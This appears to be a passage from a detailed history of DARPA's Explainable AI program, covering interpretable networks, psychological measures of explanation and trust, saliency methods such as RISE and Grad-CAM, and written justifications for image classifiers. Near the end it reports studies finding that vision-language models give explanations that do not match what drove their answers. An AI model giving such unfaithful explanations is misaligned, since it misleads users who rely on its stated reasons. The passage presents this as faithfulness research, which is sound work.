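Rudin proposes making the neural network itself more interpretable. In one design, the network stores parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It then measures how closely parts of a bird in a new photograph resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. The comparisons a user sees are the ones that produced the answer, and these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes that Rudin's group adapted. But the similarity scores depend on earlier layers that people still cannot interpret. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully from partially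 interpretable models, and only the partial kind has matched the accuracy of black boxes on photographs. They promise less for game-playing agents, and list interpretable reinforcement learning among ten open challenges.

DARPA's chart is therefore roughly right for many of the program's tasks, if explainability means that a person can follow the whole calculation. But DARPA presented it as describing machine learning in general. The program also had the means to replace the chart with measurements, because DARPA's call required the evaluator to record both learning performance and the effectiveness of explanations, and to test existing methods as a baseline.

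### Guided Zoom

One result from the program suggests that work on explanation can raise accuracy. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018), a paper from several institutions including Boston University, a partner in Berkeley's team, deals with classifying photographs of very similar things, such as 200 species of bird. A network's first choice is often wrong on such images even though the right answer is among its top few. For dog breeds, the first choice was correct 86.9 percent of the time, while the top five included the correct breed 98.9 percent of the time.

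Guided Zoom uses saliency maps to choose among the top candidates:

1. For each training image that the network classifies correctly, a saliency map finds the spot that most supports the answer, and the program cuts out a patch around it. It then blacks out that spot and repeats the process up to twice, which might yield a bird's head, then its tail, then a wing.
2. A second network learns to identify the species from these patches alone.
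3. For a new image, the program cuts out patches that support each of the top three or five candidates. The second network scores how well each patch fits its candidate.
4. The program adds the scores, with a weight of 0.4 for the original network and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three patches. The highest total wins.

Suppose the original network gives a yellow-throated vireo 0.50 and a yellow-breasted chat 0.45. If the vireo's patches score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, its total is 0.40. If the chat's patches score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, its total is 0.56, and the program changes its answer to the chat. (The species come from an example in the paper, but the scores are invented.)

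Turek presented the results in 2021 under the heading "XAI can improve ML performance". The last column of the table is calculated from his figures.

| Test images | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 11% |

The figures in the paper are the same or slightly higher. The gains were smaller when Bargal and colleagues started from a stronger network that already used several parts of each image, with increases from 86.5 to 87.7 percent for birds and from 89.9 to 90.7 percent for aircraft.

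These results show that a saliency map can contain information that helps correct a network's mistakes. They are much weaker evidence about the trade-off, because the experiments involved no users and measured only performance, the vertical axis of DARPA's chart. The finished system has two networks instead of one, which may make it harder to explain. The published comparisons also don't separate the benefit of checking the evidence from the benefit of giving a second network a closer view of the image.

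### The dispute since the program ended

In his briefing during the program's last year, Turek added a set of "XAI Techniques" to the chart but still labeled it "notional". The program had not turned the chart into a plot of results. DARPA has not withdrawn it, and a copy of the original slides on its website dates from February 2025.

Since then, the main work in AI has moved further toward raw data. The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 are very large neural networks that work with text, images and computer code, and no rule list or small decision tree can do what they do. The top left of DARPA's chart, where performance is high and explainability is low, describes these systems better than it described those of 2016. This does not weaken Rudin's argument about courts, lenders and hospitals, where the data often still come as tables and a short model may do just as well.

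Rudin proposes settling the matter one application at a time. Any organization that introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The organization would therefore have to try those methods first, and regulators and the public could see how much accuracy the black box adds.

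## 2017 to 2019: what the psychology team contributed

The explainability axis of DARPA's chart had no units, so the program needed another way to tell whether an explanation had worked. DARPA gave this problem to the psychology team, which IHMC led. The team included Robert Hoffman of IHMC, Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University, Gary Klein of the company MacroCognition, and William Clancey, who had built GUIDON on MYCIN's rules more than 30 years earlier.

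DARPA's 2016 call set the team's timetable. A draft summary of psychological theories was due after six months and the final version after 12. A computational model for predicting how well an explanation would work was due after 24 months. The team would then test the model's predictions every year against the development teams' results. Throughout, it would advise the developers on what makes an explanation effective and the evaluator on how to measure it. A successful model would have let developers compare designs on a computer before recruiting people for an experiment.

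### Theories of explanation

DARPA's call cites Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist who studies what explanations do for people. Drawing on her work, Mueller and colleagues write in their 2019 literature review that people use explanations to diagnose problems, predict events and justify decisions, and that the purpose determines which explanation is good. For example, a driver with a flat battery may only need to know that the car won't start today, while a mechanic needs to know what drained the battery.

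Lombrozo and Nadya Vasilyeva also found that people prefer explanations that give a mechanism. In one of their examples, learning that visitors to a museum's portrait gallery donate more often is less satisfying than learning that seeing faces makes people feel generous. Many explanations of classifiers resemble the less satisfying one, since they list features that correlated with an answer.

People also prefer simple explanations, and they demand disproportionately more evidence before they accept a complex one. This is often sensible, as when a car's headlights and radio fail together and one flat battery is a better guess than two separate faults. But a neural network's answer may depend on thousands of small influences, and a user with this preference may choose a simple, false explanation over the true one.

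In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described another weakness, the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand complex systems better than they do. Many drivers would say they know how cruise control works, but some would hesitate if asked whether it brakes on a steep descent. In the team's description of a basic system, it only stops accelerating. Having people explain a system in their own words exposes such gaps. Because of the illusion, a user's claim to understand an AI system is weak evidence that they do. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) warn that more explanatory material may make a system seem trustworthy without improving understanding.

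The computer scientist Tim Miller argued in 2017 that explanations are contrastive, meaning that they explain why one thing happened rather than another. Suppose an operator asks why a drone turned back. "The battery was below 30 percent" is a good answer if the operator expected the drone to continue, and it can leave out the wind, the route and most of the sensor readings. If the operator expected the drone to land where it was, the same answer is useless. A contrastive explanation can therefore be much shorter than a full causal account, but it has to address the alternative the user has in mind.

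Users also produce explanations themselves. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, means reasoning from an observation to the hypothesis that would best account for it. For example, an analyst's software might flag three harmless trucks as suspicious, all filmed at dusk. The analyst considers coincidence, an unusual model of truck and long shadows, and decides that shadows are the most likely cause. This conclusion may be wrong if the analyst didn't think of the real cause, and the next video may refute it.

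Klein's data/frame account of sense-making covers what happens after that first guess. A frame is a story or picture that organizes what a person notices, such as "shadows confuse this software". An analyst with this frame pays attention to the light in each new video. If the software then flags a harmless truck at noon, the analyst can search for a shadow, dismiss the case as a fluke or look for a better frame. People often keep a simple frame for too long, and psychologists call the arguments they use to protect it "knowledge shields".

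Mueller and colleagues present the research as about three dozen hypotheses, most of which do not conflict. They caution that much of the evidence comes from schoolchildren or from college students solving simplified problems. An experienced intelligence analyst using complicated software may behave differently.

### Explaining as an exchange

The team concluded from these theories that explaining is an exchange in which the user explores the system. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues write in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) that being an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction." The same sentence can explain a drone's behavior to one operator and not to another, depending on their goals, knowledge and expectations. Users also form hypotheses about a system, and a fixed text gives them no way to test these.

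Studies of people explaining things to each other support the same conclusion. In 1993, Hilary and Peter Johnson analyzed conversations in which experts taught novices to do statistical analysis. The experts added new information when the learner had completed part of the task. An explanation written in advance cannot be timed to the learner's progress in this way.

The team suggested ways for users to explore an AI system. In "adjustable replay", a user returns the system to an earlier state, changes one feature of a case and reruns the case. A user might also retrain a copy of the system on different examples and see which answers change. Exploration also helps when a system keeps learning after people start to use it, because an earlier explanation of how it works may no longer be true.

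The evidence for the claim is mixed. In a 2012 study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, people used a music recommender for five days and could correct it, for example by telling it to consider a song's tempo or popularity. Some participants received a fuller explanation of how it worked at the start. They quickly developed a sound understanding of its reasoning, which the others failed to do in five days, but they were no better at correcting it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the most effective participants learned by using the recommender. The people whose understanding improved most during the study also adjusted it most efficiently.

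Later experiments by Lamia Alam, a member of the team, support the view that timing matters. When people used a simulated medical diagnosis system, explanations affected their trust and satisfaction only when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. However, according to the 2019 review, exploring individual cases may not be enough for users to understand a system as a whole.

### The process model

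Hoffman and colleagues turned the program's central idea into a chain of steps that researchers could measure:

1. The user receives some instruction and forms a first mental model of the task and the system.
2. The system explains its outputs. Independent researchers judge the explanation against a goodness checklist, and users rate their satisfaction with it.
3. The user forms a better mental model. Researchers find out what the user now believes, for example by asking for a prediction of the system's next output.
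4. The better mental model helps the user do the task. Researchers measure the success, speed and errors of the user and the system together.
5. It also helps the user decide when to trust the system and rely on it. Researchers use a trust questionnaire and can record when the user follows the system's advice.

Every link in this chain is a hypothesis. A satisfying explanation may leave the user with a false mental model, and a user may perform well without understanding much. In an experiment from the 1980s that the team cites, people learned to control a simulated industrial process though their understanding of it remained limited or even wrong. Measuring only their performance would not have revealed this.

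Mueller and colleagues reviewed studies of people using explainable AI systems and found that few had measured participants' mental models directly. Most systems gave reasons for single decisions and left participants to work out how the system behaved in general. Studies usually had fewer than 100 participants, and those of college students typically had about 20. No study had given a control group obviously poor explanations. Without such a group, researchers can't tell whether people benefit from a good explanation or from receiving any explanation at all. The team urged AI researchers to report their instructions, procedures and control conditions as experimental psychologists do.

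To measure performance, the team recommended comparing people who use the full system with people who use it with the explanations disabled. Another option is to count how many cases a user works through before reaching a set standard, which would allow comparisons between very different systems.

### Goodness and satisfaction

The goodness checklist has seven yes-or-no items. For example, judges decide whether an explanation is detailed enough, helps them know how to use the tool, and lets them know how accurate the tool is. The judges should not be the people who built the system.

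Users fill in the satisfaction scale after they have worked with the system. They rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), including these:

- From the explanation, I understand how the tool works.
- This explanation of how the tool works has sufficient detail.
- This explanation of how the tool works is useful to my goals.
- This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the tool.

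The team tested the scale in two small studies. At a DARPA meeting, 35 people, mostly computer scientists and other researchers, rated each of nine candidate items as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The team counted the first two answers as support and converted the result to a number between −1 and 1, in effect by this formula:

score = 2 × (share of raters who support the item) − 1

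A score of 0.50 means three quarters of the raters supported an item. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the minimum for the average score. Computer scientists averaged 0.60, but raters with doctorates averaged only 0.43, as did those who called themselves researchers. The team still considered the agreement reasonably high. It dropped one item, about irrelevant details, because many raters found it confusing. Counting "useful but not essential" as support made the test easier to pass. The raters were mainly people who build AI systems, and only three were psychologists and one was a test pilot.

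In the second study, eight students and junior researchers at IHMC used the scale to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control and phone directions. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large, but with so few people it did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.08 rather than p < 0.05).

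The published figures also contain mistakes. The test statistic, F = 0.455, is far too small for that p-value. A value of 4.55 would fit, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. Scores above 40 are impossible on eight items worth at most 5 points each, so the volunteers must have used a different version of the scale or a different scoring system. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale "is valid", a much stronger claim than these two studies can support.

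A deeper problem in the second study's materials is that a person who knew nothing about forecasting could be satisfied by a false explanation. One of the bad explanations was that computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up the most common path of past hurricanes that started in the same place. This explanation is simple and plausible, but false.

Neither the checklist nor the scale has an item on whether the explanation is true. The items about accuracy concern the tool's accuracy. Yet the team's literature review lists truthfulness among the features of a good explanation. Several of the program's methods could produce reasons that had played no part in a system's decision, and such explanations could still score high on both instruments.

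Most items on the two instruments are almost identical, and one item on the goodness checklist is whether the explanation is "satisfying", which the user is supposed to decide. The difference is that an outside judge completes the checklist in advance, while a user completes the other instrument after trying to do something with the explanation.

In 2023, the team published *Measures for explainable AI*, a journal version of its report. This version omits the validation figures and the satisfaction item about when to trust the tool. The team acknowledges in the paper that it had tested its measures only in small studies, and recommends further research on their validity.

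### Finding out what users believe

A questionnaire about satisfaction cannot show whether a user's mental model is correct, so Hoffman and colleagues collected about a dozen methods for revealing it. They include:

- **Prediction.** The user predicts what the system will do in a new case, says how confident the prediction is and gives a reason.
- **Teach-back.** The user explains the system in their own words.
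- **Glitch detection.** The user looks for mistakes that researchers have planted in an explanation.
- **Diagramming.** The user draws the system's parts and the relations between them.
- **ShadowBox Lite.** The user lists what is right and wrong with a proposed explanation, then compares the list with an expert's.

Prediction is quick and easy to score. The richer methods produce sentences or diagrams, which researchers can break down into separate statements. The team's sample explanation of cruise control contains six statements, including that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. A user who mentions three of them has a mental model that is 50 percent complete by this measure. The percentage doesn't include the user's false beliefs, so researchers have to count those separately.

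Hoffman and colleagues advise using more than one method to assess mental models, because the results can differ. In one earlier study, people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting its behavior. To save time, researchers could study the mental models of 10 to 12 participants in detail. If those with better mental models also performed better, later studies could measure performance alone.

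In *Measures for explainable AI*, the team also objects to relying on prediction, because if users can predict everything a system will do, it is unclear why they need the system. This objection is weaker when users are predicting where the system will fail, which is what DARPA's analyst and operator most needed to know.

The team also wanted to know why users ask for explanations. Existing curiosity questionnaires treat curiosity as a personality trait, with items such as liking to discover new places. The team instead wrote a checklist of six reasons for wanting an explanation, such as wanting to know what the AI just did, or being surprised by it and wanting to know what they had missed. Developers can use the answers to learn which parts of a system need explaining. The answers may also show that an explanation has stifled curiosity, which can happen if it contains too much detail or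 leaves the user no way to ask another question.

### Why more trust is not always better

Hoffman and colleagues distinguish justified from unjustified trust, and justified from unjustified mistrust, because a system can be more reliable in some conditions than in others. If a system is right on 95 percent of daytime images and 60 percent of nighttime images, its users should usually accept its answers by day and check them at night. An explanation that reveals a weakness should reduce trust in the cases where the weakness matters.

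They also expect trust to change as people use a system. A skeptical user might receive a good explanation and justifiably begin to trust an image classifier. Then the classifier makes a mistake that no person would make, and the user stops believing any of its answers, including the many correct ones. With more explanations and experience, the user may eventually learn which answers to accept.

The team's trust questionnaire is poorly suited to recording this. The team adapted most of the eight items from a scale developed for drivers learning to use cruise control. One item is "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Anyone who understood the day-and-night system should disagree, but disagreeing lowers the trust score. A user who trusts the system only by day could also have the same total as a user who trusts it only at night. To find out whether trust is justified, researchers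 have to compare it with the system's performance case by case.

Hoffman and colleagues recommend repeating some of the new questionnaire's items after individual trials, because the scales they reviewed treat trust as a fixed state. They report no test of the questionnaire. They argue that it should be reliable because its items resemble those of established scales, but a new selection of reworded items may not be as reliable as the original scales.

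### The computational model

The team completed its summary of theories, a literature review, in February 2018, about three months before the final version was due. A year later it issued an expanded edition with nearly 200 more references. The computational model was due around May 2019.

The expanded review states that psychology had no comprehensive theory of explanation that made strong predictions. That alone would have made it hard to build a model that predicts which explanations help people. A finding such as "people prefer simple explanations" doesn't specify how strong the preference is. To predict whether three sentences would help a drone operator more than a heat map, a model would need to calculate how much simplicity helps and how much the missing detail hurts. If explaining is an interaction, the model would also need information about the operator's knowledge, goals and expectations.

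These difficulties did not rule out formal models altogether. The team cites a program by Scott Friedman, Kenneth Forbus and Bruce Sherin that uses formal logic to build and revise mental models from fragmentary information. A narrower model might also have been feasible, such as one that predicted average results for one kind of user on one task. But in its report on measurement, the team concentrated on methods for finding out what real users believe.

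The models in the team's reports are conceptual diagrams, with boxes for the stages of explanation and arrows between them. Mueller and colleagues note that AI researchers have traditionally treated such diagrams as first drafts of a program's design. *Measures for explainable AI* describes the process model as a guide to what researchers should measure, and calls it "deficient" as a psychological model. Neither that article nor the 2018 report describes software that predicts an explanation's effect, or a test of such predictions against the development teams' results. IHMC may have delivered such software to DARPA without publishing it. The development team at Rutgers produced the program's most mathematical account of how people interpret explanations, a theory about heat maps.

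The psychology team produced more practical advice. In 2021, Mueller and colleagues introduced a set of design principles and a "Self-Explanation Scorecard", which developers can use to consider how well a system helps users explain it to themselves. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023) presents twelve principles on similar themes, including changes in trust and the importance of context.

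The measures had more influence within the program than the theory did. Some development teams adopted them in later years, and the Naval Research Laboratory drew on them for its evaluation. But the psychology team did not specify what score would be good enough. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate how standards vary with surgery, where a specialist in carpal tunnel syndrome, a common wrist problem, might be in trouble with a success rate below 90 percent, while a spinal surgeon with a rate of 90 percent would seem miraculous. The team considered such thresholds a policy matter that its measures could not settle.

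## 2016 to 2019: heat maps and written reasons for image classifiers

The psychology team's scales had no item on whether an explanation was true. This gap mattered for the team led by the University of California, Berkeley, which produced written reasons and heat maps for image classifiers. The team included Boston University, the University of Amsterdam and the company Kitware, and its members had different views of what an explanation had to show.

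### Writing a reason for a bird

The team's first method for written reasons predates the program by more than a year. In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues trained a network to complete sentences such as "This is a western grebe because...". They wanted explanations to mention features that are both visible in the photograph and distinctive of the species, such as the grebe's red eye. A description of the photograph isn't enough, because a large bird with a white neck and a black back could also be a Laysan albatross. A definition of the species may list features that the photograph doesn't show.

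A classifier with 84 percent accuracy first chose the species. Another network then wrote the sentence one word at a time, using the words so far, the classifier's image features and the chosen species. It learned from 11,788 photographs of 200 North American species, each with five sentences that people had written to describe the bird, not to explain its identification. Training reduced this quantity:

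loss = −log p(human sentence | photograph, species) − λ × average p(species | generated sentence)

The first term, the relevance loss, is small when the network gives a high probability to the words a person used about that photograph, so it keeps the sentences close to what is visible. But people often wrote things like "a white bird with grey wings", which fits many species, so the other term rewards distinctive sentences. The network generates its own sentences, and a separate text classifier predicts the species from each sentence alone. The reward is the probability the classifier gives to the correct species, and λ sets the weight of the reward.

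Suppose, using invented numbers, that the text classifier gives the western grebe a probability of 0.02 for a sentence that mentions a white neck, and 0.40 for one that also mentions a red eye. Training then pushes the network toward the longer sentence 20 times as strongly. The real text classifier was not very accurate: it identified the species from 22 percent of human-written sentences, though random guessing would have been right only 0.5 percent of the time.

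The reward does not depend on the photograph, so a sentence about a red eye earns it even when the bird's eye is hidden. Hendricks and colleagues saw a related effect when they deliberately gave the network the wrong species. When they labeled a photograph of a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, which is a very colorful bird, the network's text included colors that the swallow did not have.

Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system on 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank. Five equally good versions would each average 3. The full system averaged 2.78. A version that received only the species, and so wrote the same sentence for every photograph of that species, came next with 2.92. The experts therefore ranked the explanations only slightly better when the system also used the photograph.

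### Justification and introspection

Hendricks and colleagues called these sentences justifications, because they explain to a user how the visible evidence fits the classifier's answer. They distinguished these from introspective explanations, which describe how the model arrived at the answer. An example of the latter is "filter 2 has a high activation", which would mean nothing to most users.

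The team kept this distinction in later work. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) compare a justification to one person's explanation of another's actions. They concede that it would not necessarily help an engineer debug a system, but argue that explaining why someone would call an animal a calico cat is a basic AI problem in its own right. The comparison is less reassuring for DARPA's analyst, who has to decide whether to rely on an answer, because a person can think of a good reason for someone else's mistake.

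The sentences were not always true of the photograph either. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, acknowledged that such systems may mention features that are typical of a species but absent from the image. They added a "phrase-critic", which works as follows:

1. The sentence writer produces 100 candidate sentences, and the program discards those that are not fluent.
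2. It splits the others into phrases such as "red beak".
3. An existing model finds the region of the photograph that best matches each phrase and scores the match.
4. The critic combines the phrases, regions and scores into one number for each sentence, and the sentence with the highest number wins.

The critic learned from pairs of sentences, one correct and one with a changed detail, such as "yellow beak" in place of "yellow belly". Training penalized the critic unless it scored the correct sentence at least one point higher.

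People then checked the sentences for 2,000 photographs. Every phrase was correct in 62.0 percent of the sentences that the critic chose, compared with 52.1 percent without the critic. One incorrect sentence described a bird's beak as red, when the beak was black and the bird was holding a red fruit.

The critic also helped answer DARPA's question "Why not something else?" It looks for a feature of a similar species that fits the photograph badly. The lack of a long flat bill, for example, distinguishes a crested auklet from a red-faced cormorant. *Generating visual explanations with natural language* (Hendricks, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2021), a later account of the whole system, reports that the system's explanations can help people decide whether to accept an AI system's decision.

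These checks all compare the sentence with the photograph. The critic does not use the classifier, so it cannot show whether the features mentioned in a sentence influenced the classifier's answer.

### Pointing to the evidence

Park and colleagues gave users a highlighted region along with a written reason, and trained the system on reasons that people had written for the purpose. They collected two datasets:

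- VQA-X covers visual question answering (VQA), with 41,817 written reasons for 32,886 pairs of questions and answers. Park and colleagues favored questions that a person would have to be at least nine years old to answer, because it is hard to explain why a banana is yellow.
- ACT-X covers 397 activities, such as juggling and mowing a lawn, with three written reasons for each of 18,030 images.

For some of the images, people also marked the regions that best supported the answer.

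The system answers the question first. It then uses the image, the question and its answer to compute an attention map, a 14 × 14 grid of weights that add up to 1. Regions with higher weights contribute more to the written reason, which the system generates next. The system learned where to point only because pointing at useful regions led to better sentences, as training did not use the marked regions.

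Judges compared the system's reasons with human ones for images on which it had answered correctly. In a separate test, participants guessed whether the system's answer was correct, as it was in half of the cases. The table gives the results of both tests in percent, with VQA-X before ACT-X.

| Version | Reasons at least as good as a person's | Correct guesses about the system |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | 57.5 / 51.5 |
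| Trained on descriptions instead of reasons | 34.5 / 22.9 | 66.5 / 72.5 |
| Written reason without pointing | 40.1 / 21.4 | 61.5 / 76.5 |
| Full system | 45.1 / 38.2 | 70.0 / 80.5 |

The improvement in guessing is large, but the test was easier than an analyst's job. An analyst has the system's answer but not the correct one. Participants saw the correct answer and the explanation, but not the system's answer, which the explanation often revealed. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether a man looks happy, and the correct answer is no. The system's explanation is that he has a smile on his face, so anyone reading it can tell that the system answered yes and was wrong.

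The highlighted region has a similar weakness, because the system uses one attention map to choose its answer and another to write the reason. Park and colleagues compared both maps with the regions that people had marked, using a correlation that is 0 for unrelated maps and 1 for identical rankings. On VQA-X, the answer map scored 0.22 and the reason map scored 0.34. On ACT-X, the scores were 0.01 and 0.39. Park and colleagues count this as better pointing, but it also means that the explanation pointed to much more sensible places than the map that helped produce the answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), printed the two maps side by side.

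### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), at Boston University, wanted explanations that depended on the classifier itself. They wrote in *RISE* that explainers trained on human reasons "do not produce high-fidelity explanations". Their alternative, Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, needs no additional training and no access to the network's internals. It hides random parts of an image many times and records how the classifier's score changes. A pixel is important if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

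The formula for the importance of a pixel x is

S(x) ≈ 1 / (N × E[M]) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(x)

In this formula, I is the image and N is the number of masks. Mᵢ(x) is 1 if mask i leaves pixel x visible and 0 if it blacks it out. The term f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) is the classifier's score for the class in question when mask i is applied to the image. E[M] is the average share of masks in which a pixel is visible. The sum adds up the scores of all the masked images where pixel x is visible, and the division turns it into an average.

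An invented example image has four cells, with A and B in the top row and C and D below. A cat's head is in A, its body is in B, and the rest is grass. RISE would draw masks at random, but for simplicity this example uses the six masks that show exactly two cells.

| Visible cells | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.6 |
| A and D | 0.6 |
| B and C | 0.3 |
| B and D | 0.3 |
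| C and D | 0.0 |

Each cell is visible in half of the masks, so N × E[M] is 6 × 0.5 = 3. A's importance is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.7, and B's is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5. C and D each get (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.0) / 3 = 0.3. The heat map is therefore hottest at the head. The grass scores above zero because it was often visible with part of the cat, so only the differences between cells are meaningful.

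For images of 224 × 224 pixels, Petsiuk and colleagues drew masks on a 7 × 7 grid, enlarged them so that their edges became soft, and shifted each by a random distance. They used a coarse grid because hiding pixels individually would have created far too many possible masks, and because scattered small changes can mislead a classifier. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, so explaining a single answer required running the classifier thousands of times.

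The method could expose mistakes. One network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the heat map for "cow" was centered on the only black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training images may have included few black sheep.

### Deletion and insertion

Researchers had often judged heat maps by whether they highlighted the object that a person would point to. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a classifier may recognize a car partly by the road. A map that honestly shows the road would lose points in such a comparison. They proposed two tests that involve no human opinion:

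- **Deletion** removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the highest, and tracks the classifier's score. If the map is right, the score should collapse quickly. The result is the area under the curve, between 0 and 1, and lower is better.
- **Insertion** starts with a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. The score should rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

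The table shows average results for two widely used networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The Grad-CAM method uses a network's internal values.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
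| Sliding a gray square over the image | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE did best in every column, though it barely beat LIME in deletion on VGG16. LIME used only 1,000 samples per image, its default setting, while RISE used 4,000 or 8,000. The tests also suit RISE, because it finds important pixels by hiding parts of the image, and the deletion test checks them the same way.

Hiding parts of an image creates pictures unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may respond to the damage. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that an oval patch restored on a plain background might look like a balloon, so they began insertion with a blurred image. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) still uses both tests but treats them as imperfect because of this problem.

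### Do the heat maps reflect the network?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a different check, which replaces a network's weights with random numbers. The weights store everything the network has learned, so if the heat map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Some popular methods do poorly on this check. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), a method called LRP still draws the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network's layers have been randomized. A user would probably find that map convincing because it follows the bird so closely.

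*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the check's results depend on the task and the data, and pointed out that nobody knows what the correct map would be.

RISE depends on the network's actual scores, an advantage over methods that mostly trace edges, but its maps can be unstable. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) reports three runs per image with 32,768 masks, about four times the largest number in the original experiments, and the maps still differed for some images. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes a case in which RISE produces almost the same map regardless of the image, because of a bias in how it generates masks.

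Even a stable map leaves out a lot. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) considers methods like RISE closer to faithful than those that use only a network's gradients, because they measure what the model does when evidence is removed. But methods like RISE reduce the result to one score per region, which can't show, for example, that two regions matter only in combination. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues that the deletion and insertion tests don't check whether a map separates a class from a similar one, so a map could pass both and still not help a user who wants to know why the model didn't label an animal a fox.

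### Do the written reasons reflect the network?

Testing a written reason was harder in 2018, because it required changing one named feature of a photograph and leaving the rest alone. Image-editing models have since made this practical. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images and can explain their answers in words. In one example, a model gives the strings of a racket as the reason for its answer. The testing software replaces the strings with a solid surface, checks that little else has changed and repeats the question. The model gives the same answer and still mentions the strings.

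The answer can stay the same if other evidence is enough to support it, but the new explanation must not rely on something that is gone. On 300 images, the six models gave a consistent answer and explanation in 44 to 60 percent of tests. A language model judged the results, and switching to a different one lowered the top score from 60 to 54 percent. Newer models had overtaken all six by the time the paper appeared. Ding and colleagues also stress that passing the test does not prove that an explanation matches the model's internal process, although failing it is evidence of a mismatch.

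*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed one object from the image in each of about 5,300 test cases and measured how much the probabilities of a model's answers changed. Faithful explanations would mention the object more often when removing it had a larger effect. Explanations from eight openly available models sometimes left out an object whose removal had a large effect and mentioned one whose removal had little. Reasons that the models wrote after answering, as the Berkeley systems did, matched the size of the effect more closely than reasoning they wrote beforehand, even though the earlier reasoning could influence the answer.

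## 2017 to 2021: visual question answering and the labeling of single neurons

The Berkeley team's written reasons could sound right without reflecting how the system had reached its answer. Two other teams tried to draw explanations more directly from the network that produced the answer. Both worked mainly on visual question answering (VQA), the task of Berkeley's VQA-X dataset. The task resembles the analyst's job in DARPA's call because a person asks a question about an image and must decide whether to believe the answer.

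Raytheon BBN Technologies led one team, with MIT, Georgia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin, that built the Explainable Question Answering System (EQUAS). Gunning and Aha illustrate the plan with a bicycle. If some units, or neurons, in the network respond to wheels and others to handlebars, the system can explain that an object is a bicycle because it has both. This requires knowing which neurons mattered for an answer and what each of them responds to. EQUAS researchers had Grad-CAM for the first problem and Network Dissection for the second.

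SRI International led the other team, with the universities of Toronto and Guelph and the University of California, San Diego. The team's explanations relied mostly on the attention maps that a network uses while computing an answer. SRI also ran several of the program's more informative experiments on users.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced their method before the program began. In an image network, a unit looks for the same pattern everywhere in the image, so its output is a grid of numbers called a feature map. Grad-CAM uses the last layer that still has such grids, because its units respond to complex things such as parts of objects. It works as follows:

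1. The network processes the image and the question, and the user picks an answer to explain. The network's score for that answer is y.
2. For each position in each feature map, the program calculates a gradient, which is how fast y would rise if the number there rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over each map. The average is the map's weight.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative results with zero.

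As formulas, with Aₖ(i, j) for the value of map k at position (i, j) and Z for the number of positions:

αₖ = (1 / Z) × Σ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose a network is shown a photograph of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap and asked what color the hydrant is. The network has two feature maps with four positions each, one responding to yellow and the other to red. For the answer "yellow", the averaged gradients are 0.5 for the yellow map and −0.2 for the red map. For "red", they are −0.3 and 0.6.

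| Position | Yellow map | Red map | Heat for "yellow" | Heat for "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |

In a similar real case from Selvaraju and colleagues, the heat map for "yellow" covers the hydrant's cap, the map for "red" covers the lower part, and the map for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant. A user can therefore look at the evidence even for an answer the system rejected.

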